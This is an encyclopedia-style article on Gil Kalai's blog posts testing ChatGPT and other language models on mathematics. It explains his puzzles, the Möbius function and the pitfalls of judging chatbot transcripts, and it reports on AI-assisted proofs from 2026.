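# Gil Kalai's Blog Posts Testing ChatGPT and Other Language Models on Mathematics

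## Kalai, his blog and what it means to test a chatbot on mathematics

Gil Kalai is an Israeli mathematician who works mainly in combinatorics, the study of discrete objects such as networks, arrangements and finite sets. He writes the blog *Combinatorics and more*, where in 2023 he began to report on mathematical questions he had put to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. By November 2026 Kalai was reporting on the blog that AI had settled problems he had posed himself, including the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

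Kalai took his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1983 under Micha Perles, held a postdoctoral position at MIT and joined the Hebrew University's faculty in 1985. Toufik Mansour's introduction to his *Interview with Gil Kalai* (2022) singles out Kalai's work on randomized versions of the simplex algorithm and the disproof of Borsuk's conjecture. The simplex algorithm is a standard method for finding the best solution under many linear constraints. It moves along the edges of a convex polytope, a many-dimensional relative of the cube and the pyramid, until it reaches the best corner. Karol Borsuk had asked in the 1930s whether every bounded set in d-dimensional space can be cut into d + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. Kalai and Jeff Kahn showed in 1993 that this is not always possible in high enough dimensions.

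Kalai also poses problems for other people. In 1989 he conjectured that every centrally symmetric polytope in d dimensions has at least 3^d faces, counting faces of every dimension and the polytope itself. For a cube, the count is 8 corners, 12 edges, 6 squares and the cube itself, which makes 27, or 3^3. He is also frank about problems he failed to solve. He told Mansour that the g-conjecture for spheres, a statement about the possible numbers of faces of a triangulated sphere, "was my personal holy grail, but I could not solve it".

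Many computer scientists know him instead for doubting that quantum computers will ever work at scale. He conjectures that errors in these machines are correlated, and that this would create major obstacles to building them. He defended his conjectures again in *Scott Aaronson's View of my View About Quantum Computing* (2026).

### The blog and its Test Your Intuition questions

*Combinatorics and more* publishes news of recent proofs, guest posts by other mathematicians and seminar announcements, and there is a good deal of discussion in the comments. Crowell (2021), in *combinatorics and more a tour*, a guide to the blog for the American Mathematical Society, recommended its posts on polymath projects, among others. Polymath projects are open online collaborations in which many mathematicians work on one problem, and Kalai has run two. According to the blog index ooh.directory, *Combinatorics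 and more* has roughly three posts a month. Between November 2022 and May 2024, the busiest month was March 2023, with seven posts.

Test Your Intuition (TYI) is Kalai's numbered series of posts that ask readers to guess an answer before they see the solution. It had reached number 61 by late November 2026. Some of the questions are jokes. Number 40, for example, asked what there was to celebrate on 28 September 2019, and the answer was the tenth birthday of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. In number 56, *Timothy Chow's Amazing Fifteen Boxes Puzzle (TYI 56)*, two people look for two prizes hidden at random in fifteen boxes.

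The most important questions for testing a chatbot contain a trap. One asks whether tr(ABAB) = tr(ABBA) for any two n-by-n matrices A and B, where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The two traces can differ. If A and B are 2-by-2 matrices with zeros everywhere except for a 1 in the top right corner of A and a 1 in the bottom left corner of B, then tr(ABAB) = 1 and tr(ABBA) = 0. Students learn that moving a matrix from the end of a product to the front does not change the trace, and it is easy to misremember this as allowing any reordering, even though such moves never turn ABBA into ABAB.

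In TYI 30, from September 2017, you throw a fair die until a 6 appears. What is the expected number of throws, given that every throw came up even? The tempting answer is 3, because the odd faces seem irrelevant and a three-sided die marked 2, 4 and 6 takes three throws on average to show a 6. *A very strange probability paradox*, an essay on related puzzles, reports that most people who answered Kalai's post said 3, and describes the blog's audience as "fairly math literate".

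The right answer is 3/2. *A die problem* (Stinson, 2021), which credits the puzzle to Elchanan Mossel, gives the full calculation. For the first 6 to come on throw i with no odd throws before it, the first i − 1 throws must each be a 2 or a 4 and the next must be a 6, which has probability (1/3)^(i−1) × 1/6. Adding these probabilities over all i gives 1/4, the chance that a 6 comes before any odd number. Multiplying each probability by its i before adding gives 3/8. The conditional expectation is 3/8 divided by 1/4, which is 3/2.

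The tempting argument fails because the condition discards whole sequences, while the three-sided die discards only single odd rolls. A long sequence has many chances to include an odd number, so the sequences that remain are mostly short, and two thirds of them end on the first throw. You can also find the answer without a series. Suppose you stop as soon as a 1, 3, 5 or 6 appears. That takes 6/4 = 3/2 throws on average, and the length of the wait doesn't depend on which of the four faces ends it, so the average is the same when that face is 6.

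A question like this tests whether a person has worked through the condition or matched the problem to a familiar one, which is roughly what we would like to know about a language model too.

### How a language model answers

Science Friday's *Chatbot Evolved ChatGPT and Generative Text Models* (2023), an introduction from the American radio program, describes models of this type as "a very advanced auto-complete". CMAP's *ChatGPT 3.5* (2023), a page from the applied mathematics center of the École polytechnique, explains that developers gather text from books and the internet and break it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training then adjusts the model to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text,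 and repeats the process. In a chat, this text includes the earlier turns of the conversation.

No step in that loop checks whether the output is true. Proofs have a recognizable style, with phrases such as "since", "hence" and "it follows that", and a model can reproduce the style well before it can reproduce the logic. In July 2022 the mathematician Heather Macbeth reported a small experiment on the discussion forum of the Lean community (2022), whose members use a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. She had asked a language model to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The output began with the empty remark that a sum is what one gets by adding. It went on to the case of one even and one odd number, with the false statement that their sum "is still even" (2 + 3 = 5), and never reached the case of two odd numbers. A correct proof takes one line: (2a + 1)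 + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1). In the same discussion Kyle Miller described using an OpenAI model to generate a review sheet for his combinatorics course and having the class work out what was wrong with it.

A confident error is a wrong answer given in the same assured tone as a right one. Early ChatGPT made such errors with numbers as well as with proofs. When one user asked for the probability of throwing a total of 7 or 11 with three dice, with the reasoning, ChatGPT gave a thorough explanation, a supposed list of the successful cases, and the figure 33/216. The correct figure is 42/216. A person who wrote out that much detail would usually have done the counting, so readers naturally trust a machine that does the same, even though it can produce the detail as easily as the answer.

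That was the situation in 2022 and 2023. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in 2022 that machine learning seemed to fail at multiplying large numbers, and that a system that could fill in and verify the informal proofs in his papers was a distant "dream task". In November 2026, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland*, he conceded that he had not imagined AI models finding the proofs themselves in less than five years.

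### What one person's transcripts can show

A single transcript is enough to show that ChatGPT can produce a false proof, or a correct proof of something new and hard, but not how often it does either. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the same model can answer the same question correctly in one conversation and incorrectly in the next. A model that fails on a question three times in ten will still answer it correctly three times running about a third of the time. Even five right answers in five fresh conversations are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 45%.

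Estimating how often a chatbot answers correctly requires many questions and a marking scheme. *GPTEval* (2023), a survey of early assessments of ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4, describes a graduate-level benchmark on which ChatGPT reached the pass mark, half the points, in 6 of 17 sets of questions. On a ten-exercise exam also covered in the survey, ChatGPT earned 20.5 points out of 40 and GPT-4 earned 24. Such scores are a much better guide to reliability than a hand-picked conversation, but they give almost no idea of where an argument broke down, which a mathematician can see by reading a transcript.

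Selection makes the problem worse, since readers see only the conversations that somebody chose to post. *Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math*, an account of getting ChatGPT to come up with a new algebraic concept, acknowledges "some human handholding and cherrypicking". The computer scientist Donald Knuth was more careful. He thought up twenty questions for ChatGPT while cycling home and later published them with the replies, editing neither (Knuth 2023). Twenty questions is a small sample, but nobody picked them after seeing the answers.

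The wording of the prompt also matters. *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020) tested four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, running each prompt five times. Small changes in wording could radically change the quality of the output. The essay concludes that when GPT-3 fails at a task, "that only proves that your prompt didn't work". Taken literally, this is too strong, because no failure could then count against a model. It seems right to say that failure on a clear, ordinary prompt shows what an ordinary user will get, but leaves open what a cleverer prompt might have produced.

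Follow-up questions are also prompts, and they can reveal the answer the questioner expects. In April 2023 Guninski (2023) posted an exchange in which a chatbot stated that π^π is known to be transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients. He replied that he thought the problem was open and asked for a reference. The chatbot apologized and agreed that it was open. Because his reply had already supplied the correction, the exchange doesn't show whether the chatbot recognized its mistake or would have withdrawn a true statement just as readily. The apology also introduced a new error by presenting π^π as a special case of a statement by Gelfond and Schneider about powers of algebraic numbers, although π is not algebraic.

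A report that "ChatGPT got this wrong" means little without a date and, preferably, the name of the model. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave several models the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems used by psychologists, each with an attractive wrong answer, much like the problems in Kalai's series. (A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball; the ball costs 5 cents, though 10 comes to mind first.) GPT-3 gave the attractive wrong answers much as people do, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 largely avoided them. Not every update makes a difference. *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023) found very similar results for the versions of 9 January and 30 January 2023, both of which did particularly poorly on olympiad problems and graduate-level proofs. Olympiad results had improved greatly by 2026, when *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to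 playing dice?*, a study of counterintuitive probability puzzles, cited a report that put LLMs at 95% on that year's USA Math Olympiad.

Contamination is the presence of a test question or its answer in the text a model was trained on, and puzzles from a popular blog are highly exposed to it. The dice question appeared on Kalai's blog in September 2017 and on two other blogs before the end of that year. By the middle of 2021 it was also in a book by Peter Winkler and in Stinson's note, with proofs. All of this predates ChatGPT. A model that answers 3/2 may have worked it out or reproduced a solution from its training text, and it is impossible to tell which from the answer alone. In this respect a right answer is less informative than a wrong one, although the same pages also discuss the wrong answer, 3, so exposure may not always help.

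The obvious remedy is to change the question. *A very strange probability paradox* keeps the condition that all throws are even and compares the wait for two 6s in a row with the wait for the second 6, consecutive or not. The wait for two in a row is shorter on average, about 2.7 throws against exactly 3, although it seems as if it should be longer. When the first two 6s are not consecutive, the wait for the second 6 is over, but the wait for two in a row continues, and the sequence usually hits an odd number and is excluded from that average. One reader commented that OpenAI's o1 model "is confused by this problem", but without the prompt or the output, the comment is about the weakest evidence of this kind.

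Finally, checking a proof takes a reader who knows the subject, whereas a few lines of code can check a count of dice throws. The set theorist Asaf Karagila describes questioning ChatGPT about one of his own proofs. ChatGPT's explanation relied on a model of set theory in which one infinite cardinal is both the least "measurable" and the least "inaccessible". Under the standard axioms, every measurable cardinal has inaccessible ones below it, so no such model can exist, and Karagila's proof used nothing like it. When he objected, ChatGPT called his objection "exactly the right pressure point". A student new to the subject could easily have accepted the first explanation.

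Even an expert grader may be harsher or more generous than usual when they know that a machine wrote the answer. To reduce this bias, *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025) mixed anonymous answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, in with the others sent to the exam graders. It also used naive prompts and supplied no course material. Kalai cannot work blind because he types in his own questions, but he has long known the problems, and his readers are well placed to correct him.

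The menu of his blog now has a heading for AI. The pages under it include "ChatGPT: Möbius Randomness", from the 2023 tests, and "Conversation with the AI program GPT3", named after the older model.

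## The first ChatGPT tests, 2023 and 2024

Kalai's page "ChatGPT: Möbius Randomness" covers a subject he already knew well. In February 2011 he wrote a post about a conjecture that the number theorist Peter Sarnak had presented in a talk on number theory and computational complexity. *The Depth Of The Möbius Function* (2011), an essay on another blog, refers readers to Kalai's post because "he stated the ideas probably clearer than I will". Kalai later discussed Möbius randomness and computational complexity, along with AI, in *Peter Sarnak is Coming to Town* on his blog Combinatorics and more.

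The subject is hard for a chatbot. Number theory textbooks give the definition, but the central conjecture is vague, and several true statements closely resemble false ones.

### The Möbius function

The Möbius function μ(n) takes a positive whole number n and gives 1, −1 or 0. If the square of a prime divides n, μ(n) = 0. Otherwise n is a product of different primes, and μ(n) is 1 if the number of primes is even and −1 if it is odd. The number 1 has no prime factors, and zero is even, so μ(1) = 1.

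| n | Prime factors | μ(n) | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −2 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 7 | −1 | −2 |
| 8 | 2 × 2 × 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 9 | 3 × 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 1 | −1 |

The zeros are partly predictable, since they include every multiple of 4 or 9. The signs of the other values are much harder to predict, and knowing the value at one number doesn't obviously help with the next. For example, 2021 = 43 × 47 gives 1, 2022 = 2 × 3 × 337 gives −1, and 2023 = 7 × 17 × 17 gives 0.

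This is why mathematicians compare the signs to coin tosses. If you toss a fair coin N times, scoring 1 for heads and −1 for tails, the total will typically be around the square root of N in size, because most of the heads and tails cancel. Of the numbers up to a million, 607,926 have a nonzero μ. That many coin tosses would typically give a total within about 780 of zero, and the sum of μ is 212.

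μ isn't random, since factoring n always gives the same value of μ(n). The claim is only that its signs cancel about as well as random ones would. In *Möbius Randomness and Dynamics*, Sarnak (2011) relates this cancellation to two famous statements about primes. The prime number theorem, which approximates the number of primes up to N as N divided by its natural logarithm, is equivalent to the statement that the sum of μ up to N, divided by N, tends to zero as N grows. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a much stronger statement, that the size of the sum is at most roughly the square root of N, or more exactly, that for every ε > 0 it stays below some constant times N^(1/2 + ε).

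The connection comes from the zeta function, ζ(s), which is the sum of 1/n^s over all positive whole numbers n when the real part of s is above 1. In that region, its reciprocal is the product of (1 − 1/p^s) over all primes p. Each term in the expanded product comes from choosing either 1 or −1/p^s for each prime. Each prime appears at most once and brings a factor of −1, so the result is the sum of μ(n)/n^s. If the sums of μ grow no faster than about the square root of N, this series for 1/ζ(s) converges whenever the real part of s is above 1/2. ζ then has no zeros there, because a zero would make 1/ζ infinite. The zeros in the strip between real parts 0 and 1 are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so they must all lie on that line, which is the Riemann hypothesis.

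In 2023, the right answer to a question about the status of the Riemann hypothesis was "open". That changed in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, as Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) recounts.

One false statement that resembles the Riemann hypothesis, and looks simpler, is the Mertens conjecture. It says that the sum of μ up to N is smaller than the square root of N for every N above 1, with no constant and no ε. This holds for every N from 2 up to at least 10^16, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985, without producing a specific N at which it fails. The comparison with coin tosses also suggests that the conjecture is false, since the running total of fair coin tosses almost surely exceeds the square root of N infinitely often. A chatbot's answer is therefore wrong if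 it treats "behaves like coin tosses" as meaning "stays below the square root".

### What counts as an independent prediction

Möbius randomness also covers attempts to predict the signs of μ(n). A rule ξ guesses 1 or −1 for every n, and its score is the sum of ξ(n)μ(n) for n up to N. A correct guess adds 1, a wrong one subtracts 1, and numbers with μ(n) = 0 don't count. The old heuristic that Sarnak calls the Möbius randomness law is that the score is small compared with N for any "reasonable" bounded rule defined independently of μ, so in the long run such a rule does no better than tossing a coin. For the rule that always guesses 1, the heuristic is equivalent to the prime number theorem.

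The difficulty is what "reasonable" means. The rule ξ = μ is obviously cheating, because every guess is correct and the score is about 0.61N, the number of integers up to N with no repeated prime factor. To exclude it, one might try to admit only the rules that a computer can evaluate quickly, in a number of steps bounded by a power of the number of digits of n. Sarnak considers this and rejects it, because he believes that a fast method of factoring exists. If it does, then μ is itself quick to compute, and the cheating rule is back in. (RSA encryption depends on factoring being slow, so this is quite a bold belief.)

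A bounded-depth circuit is a weaker kind of computation. It passes the binary digits of n through a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, however long n is. In 2011 Ben Green proved that no family of such circuits of polynomial size can predict the signs of μ better than chance in the limit. Kalai had raised this version of the question on his blog.

Green's theorem doesn't cover language models, although they also pass their input through a fixed number of layers for each token. Their layers can average over all the earlier tokens, while a bounded-depth circuit of polynomial size can't even decide whether most of its input digits are 1. A chatbot can also write out intermediate steps and use them as input for later ones, so a long answer may involve far more computation than one pass through the layers. If a chatbot gives the wrong value for μ(n), a simple factoring mistake is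 therefore a much more likely explanation than the randomness law.

### Reciting the definition and computing a value

*Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* concluded that ChatGPT was most useful for looking up mathematical facts and that its overall performance was well below that of a graduate student. This suggests that a 2023 model would recite the definition of μ and the equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis fairly reliably, but do worse when asked for μ of an unfamiliar six-digit number. Overlooking a single prime factor can change the answer from 1 to −1, and overlooking a repeated one can change it from 0 to 1 or −1.

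A chatbot can avoid the arithmetic by writing a program. In MathWorks' *Experience with chatbots generating MATLAB* (2024), two chatbots wrote programs to test the Mertens conjecture. The first wrote forty lines of code, which the reviewer found readable and correct. Its function for μ follows the textbook definition almost word for word. It factors the number, returns 0 if any prime occurs twice, and otherwise returns 1 or −1 depending on the number of factors.

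The function gives the wrong value at n = 1. MATLAB's factoring command returns 1 when given 1, so the function counts one factor and returns −1 instead of μ(1) = 1. Presumably the rest of the program handles this case separately, since the reviewer was satisfied with the whole program. If it didn't, every sum would be too low by 2, and the program would report that the Mertens conjecture fails at n = 2. A quick look at the function is unlikely to reveal the error, but comparing its output for the numbers from 1 to 10 with a table would show it immediately.

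A chatbot can score well on μ without working out any signs. Suppose it answers 0 for multiples of 4 or 9 and −1 for everything else. A third of all numbers are multiples of 4 or 9, and it gets all of those right. It also gets about half of the numbers with no repeated prime factor right, which adds about 30 percentage points. The total is roughly 64% correct, compared with 39% for always answering 0. An impressive-looking score could therefore mean only that the model can recognize multiples of 4 and 9. A fairer test would use only numbers with no repeated prime factor, for which guessing gets half of the signs right.

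### Hints, dice and riddles

Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here’s Why* tested ChatGPT on a handful of text-based brainteasers and concluded that it couldn't solve puzzles like those of Martin Gardner, who wrote the magazine's Mathematical Games column. If a chatbot gets such a puzzle wrong but solves it after a hint, how much credit it deserves depends on how much of the solution the hint contained.

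Elchanan Mossel's dice problem, number 30 in Kalai's Test Your Intuition series, is a good example. You throw a die until a 6 appears. Given that every throw was even, the expected number of throws is 3/2, though the tempting answer is 3. Mossel seems to have first used the problem in an undergraduate probability course at the University of Pennsylvania in 2014–15.

The weakest hint is "are you sure?", which contains no mathematics but does suggest that something is wrong. A better one comes from Math with Bad Drawings' *A Probability Puzzle That You’ll Get Wrong* (2017). In it, the three odd faces are labelled RESET, and whenever one comes up, the count of throws goes back to zero. You still make six throws on average until the 6 appears, but the puzzle asks only for the number since the last reset. This hint removes the confusion with a three-sided die and leaves the calculation to the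 solver.

A stronger hint would be to ask how many games end on the first throw. In 972 games, you would expect about 243 to reach a 6 without an odd throw: 162 on the first throw, 54 on the second, 18 on the third and 9 later. With a three-sided die, only 81 of 243 games would end on the first throw. These figures nearly reveal the answer, so a model that says 3/2 after seeing them has shown very little. Even a model that says 3/2 without hints may be recalling it, since solutions have been online since 2017.

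Riddles called stumpers are a useful comparison because they lead to a different kind of error. Maya Bar-Hillel, a psychologist at the Hebrew University, collects and studies them. She worked with Kalai and two others in the 1990s on a refutation of the supposed "Bible code". *Learning Psychology from Riddles* (Bar-Hillel, 2017) gives a stumper about two people on a hilltop. The older is the father of the younger, but the younger is not the son of the older. The answer is that the younger is his daughter.

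People usually have no answer to a stumper, whereas the dice problem immediately prompts a wrong one. *Stumpers*, an annotated collection of these riddles, explains that the story calls up a mental representation, typically visual, that doesn't contain the solution. Here most people picture two men. To solve the riddle they have to replace that picture, and most don't. The collection gives the proportion of people who solved each riddle, where known, which provides testers with a human baseline.

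It isn't obvious whether a language model should find stumpers easier or harder than people do. It may be less attached to a mental picture, and it may have seen many of the riddles and their solutions in training. In 2023, researchers gave stumpers to people and to four OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved more of them than the people did, but the people were better at judging whether a proposed solution was correct. Most people find a stumper harder to solve than to check, because the answer is obvious once somebody says it, but those models were better at solving than checking.

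If chatbots of that period were also worse at checking mathematical answers than at producing them, it would not be surprising for one to give a correct answer and then retract it when asked to check its work. But riddles about fathers and daughters are very different from number theory, so the finding may not apply to mathematics.

### Kalai's own view

Kalai is a prominent skeptic about quantum computers, but his argument concerns correlated errors in quantum hardware and has no bearing on language models. When he published *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), the AI heading on his blog also included a page he called "Will AI take over mathematics?". His choice to raise Möbius randomness with ChatGPT suggests that he was curious how it would handle a subject close to his own research, though he could have made the same choice whether he expected it to fail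 or hoped to learn something from it.

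## From testing models to reporting their proofs, 2025 and 2026

Kalai was still questioning ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025, when he published "Ten Recent Questions for ChatGPT". He had also tried it on the dice problem, and his post about that, "ChatGPT Meets Elchanan Mossel's Dice Problem", was among the top posts on his blog that December, along with the 2017 post that posed the problem.

By early 2026 Kalai was thinking about using the models for research, and he wrote in *Updates and Plans V* that he planned to experiment with AI tools and was "cautiously optimistic—perhaps naïve". He also mentioned that GPT-5 had recently solved a problem from a 2014 list of open questions about Boolean functions, whose inputs take only two values. In the same post he announced a paper on the diameter of polytopes, which he planned to submit to the new Journal of Open Math Problems. The paper's central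 question was settled later that year.

That January he still credited the big results to people, writing that in the age of AI "breakthroughs are still achieved by real people—but their photographs are optional". His wife had shown him a news article about progress on the Riemann hypothesis, with an AI-generated picture of two mathematicians he didn't recognize. They were supposed to be Larry Guth and James Maynard, both of whom he knows quite well.

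### An easy problem that ChatGPT got wrong

William Gasarch, who shares the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, reported a test much like Kalai's early ones in February 2026. The problem in Computational Complexity's *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026) is to find digits such that

ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320.

Here ABCDE is a five-digit number, and different letters may stand for the same digit. Gasarch found seven solutions by hand and asked ChatGPT for all the solutions to see if he had missed any, but ChatGPT missed some.

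The sum equals 10,000A + 2,000B + 300C + 40D + 5E. Every term except the last is a multiple of 20, and so is the total, 20,320, so E must be 0, 4 or 8. A must be 1 or 2. If A is 2, the other terms must add up to 320, which gives 20080, 20078 and 20104. If A is 1 and B is 5, the remaining terms must also add up to 320, which gives 15080, 15078 and 15104. The seventh solution, 14754, is the only one with B = 4. The steps are not hard, but it is easy to miss a case, and one reader of the blog admitted missing the solutions with E = 0.

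Gasarch thought a student who gave ChatGPT's answer would have earned a lot of partial credit because the approach was right, but he wanted to judge ChatGPT more harshly. Fortnow gave the problem to his paid version of ChatGPT, which wrote a program to try all the possibilities and found all seven solutions. A reader reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a version that works through a problem before answering, also got it right.

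It isn't clear which model failed. Gasarch used a free version, probably GPT-5.1, some months before he wrote the post, and one reader thought the linked conversation was with Google's Gemini. Fortnow commented that you probably shouldn't wait three months to post about what ChatGPT can't do. He had also asked ChatGPT to solve the problem by logic instead of by search, and it "did just fine", though by then the puzzle had been on LinkedIn long enough for a solution to be online. The test is decent evidence that a free chatbot could botch a simple case analysis in late 2025, but it provides very little evidence about the best models of the time, which another reader described as costing $250 a month and sometimes taking half an hour to answer.

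### Inviting machines to a polymath project

Kalai's next experiment had no known answers to compare with. In *Polymath Plus AI* (2026), Kalai, Nissan Hajaj and Ido Kaminer proposed polymath projects in which AI agents would work alongside people. The idea came from Hajaj, who works at Google Research. Kaminer is a physicist whose group built the Ramanujan Machine, a program that generates conjectures about mathematical constants.

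They wrote a standard prompt for the agents that briefly states the problem, links to an introduction and the discussion so far, and asks for a comment of three or four paragraphs. The comment can contain a new idea, a reply to someone else's idea, a proof, a counterexample, a heuristic argument or a computer program. An agent with more to contribute should post several comments, as a person would on a blog.

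Hajaj imagined the experiment growing in stages. At first, people would set up the site by hand, and every AI participant would have to find its own way to post. Agents would then get a programming interface. Later, AI would help run the site and moderate the discussion, and special tools and computing resources would follow. Kalai and his coauthors limited their effort to the first two stages. The first project started on 5 April 2026.

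The projects page covered six problems by the time Kalai (2026) published *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* in late November. They included Borsuk's problem in high dimensions, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and the sunflower conjecture. Kalai had already run two polymath projects, one on each of these conjectures. By January 2025 he had asked readers of his blog, Combinatorics and more, whether to revive Polymath3, the project on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The blog also lists a course called "AI for Mathematics" for spring 2027.

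### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made eighty years earlier. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Three points spaced 1 apart on a line give two such pairs, while an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 gives three. Four points can give five pairs, if two of these triangles share a side, but never six.

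Erdős asked how fast the largest number of pairs grows with n. A line of points gives n − 1, and other arrangements give slightly more. He conjectured that the maximum is at most n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. That exponent approaches 1 as n grows, though extremely slowly, because log log n grows without limit. The best proven upper bound was much larger, of order n^(4/3), which left plenty of room for a counterexample.

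The OpenAI model used algebraic number theory, a subject some distance from the combinatorial question, to construct arrangements with more than n^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. *Hey ChatGPT, Prove Me a Conjecture!* (Samvelyan, 2026) explains that the model gave no explicit value for ε, but that the mathematician Will Sawin soon proved that 0.014 works. For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2. But the excess over 1 in Sawin's exponent stays the same as n grows, while the excess allowed by Erdős shrinks to zero, so Erdős's conjecture fails for every choice of c. Kalai later added to his post that the figure had risen to 0.0318, and that Sawin had shown that the method can't give an exponent above about 1.2143.

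Kalai called the result "truly amazing". He compared it to Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four color theorem and thought it might be "a scientific landmark whose importance goes beyond combinatorics and beyond mathematics". Both proofs relied on a computer, but the comparison understates the machine's role here. Appel and Haken devised their argument themselves and used a computer to work through a huge number of cases. In this case the machine came up with the argument, and nine mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, wrote a paper explaining and discussing it.

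The subject was moving so quickly that in the post Kalai jokingly calls January 2026 "ancient times". In his updates, he reports that four mathematicians, inspired by the OpenAI result, disproved the Erdős–Szemerédi sum-product conjecture over the real numbers. Pablo Soberón had also used tools based on language models while brainstorming for a paper on the cascade conjecture, which Kalai himself posed in 1974. Kalai gives no opinion in the post on whether the model understands mathematics or how it reasons.

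Gasarch had suggested that month that such results might remain rare, since this one was a counterexample and the necessary mathematics was already known. OpenAI solved ten more open problems in August, and in September Gasarch (2026) admitted in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* that his suggestion "did not age well". On 1 September he told Fortnow that he would write about AI and mathematics once AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, and they agreed that this might take a while. A week later, OpenAI announced a solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

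### The Riemann hypothesis and a post on 24 November

Kalai's post of 24 November 2026 is titled "Algebraic complexity, VP ≠ VNP, Möbius Pseudorandomness, the Riemann Hypothesis, and TYI 61". Two of these subjects were in the news. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with the company's model Claude, which he said outpaced him near the end.

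Alpöge published the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the right one. According to Key Material, several different kernels, the small programs that do the checking, accepted the proof against a version of the hypothesis that people had already vetted. This addresses the risks of a bug in one kernel and a subtle error in the theorem's statement.

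For Möbius randomness, the ordinary Riemann hypothesis concerns the simplest rule for predicting the signs of μ(n), always guessing 1. The generalized hypothesis also covers rules that repeat, such as guessing 1 when n leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 and −1 otherwise. Mathematicians already knew that these rules do no better than coin tossing in the long run. They now know that the score is at most about the square root of N, up to the small ε in the exponent. The new theorem doesn't imply the broader randomness law, which also covers many reasonable rules that don't repeat. The proof also doesn't provide a faster way to factor numbers and so compute μ(n). Sophie Schmieg of Key Material gave "nothing at all" as her short answer when people asked what it meant for cryptography.

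VP ≠ VNP is a statement about how hard it is to compute certain polynomials. The determinant of a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices too, the permanent is the determinant with all the minus signs changed to plus. The determinant has a fast algorithm, but nobody knows one for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant suggested comparing them by counting the additions and multiplications needed to compute each, allowing intermediate results to be reused.

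On 24 November, Anthropic released a Lean-verified proof that the permanent needs more than polynomially many of these operations. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the bound for n-by-n matrices as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is a constant. Any fixed power n^k equals 2^(k log n), so the bound eventually exceeds it. Fortnow called the result the most important of the year in computational complexity, at least for now. The result is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP but doesn't settle that question.

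Both results were close to Kalai's interests. Around 2010 he had made several conjectures linking computational complexity and number theory, and he was planning a paper with Mrinal Kumar and Ben Lee Volk on how algebraic circuits fit in.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false

OpenAI released its papers on Kalai's two polymath problems on the same day. The first problem concerns the diameter of a polytope, the largest number of edges you may need to follow to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter of a d-dimensional polytope with n facets, or flat sides, is always at most n − d. A cube has 3 dimensions and 6 facets, and the shortest route between opposite corners follows 3 edges, which equals 6 − 3.

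The diameter matters for the simplex algorithm, which walks along edges in this way. If the shortest route is long, no rule for choosing the next edge can make the walk short. For this reason, the diameter is a major topic in Kalai's (2018) survey of the mathematics of the simplex algorithm.

In 2010 Francisco Santos constructed a counterexample to Hirsch's conjecture. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, it exceeds the conjectured bound of n − d by only about 5%. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows any bound polynomial in n and d, remained open. Researchers were divided about it, and most were unsure whether it was true.

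The classic upper bound is Kalai's own. He and Daniel Kleitman proved in 1992 that the diameter is at most about n^(log₂ d + 2). To see why, explore outwards from two corners, u and v, until you have touched more than half of the facets from each. The two sets of facets must overlap, so there is a facet that you can reach from both corners, and the rest of the route can stay inside it, one dimension lower. As long as you have touched no more than half of the facets from u, you can ignore the other half, so this part of the walk is no longer than the largest diameter for n/2 facets. The same applies to v. Writing Δ(d, n) for the largest diameter, this gives

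Δ(d, n) ≤ Δ(d − 1, n − 1) + 2Δ(d, n/2) + 2.

Applying the inequality repeatedly gives the bound. The exponent is 5 in dimension 8 and 12 in dimension 1,024. It grows slowly, but a polynomial bound would need a constant exponent.

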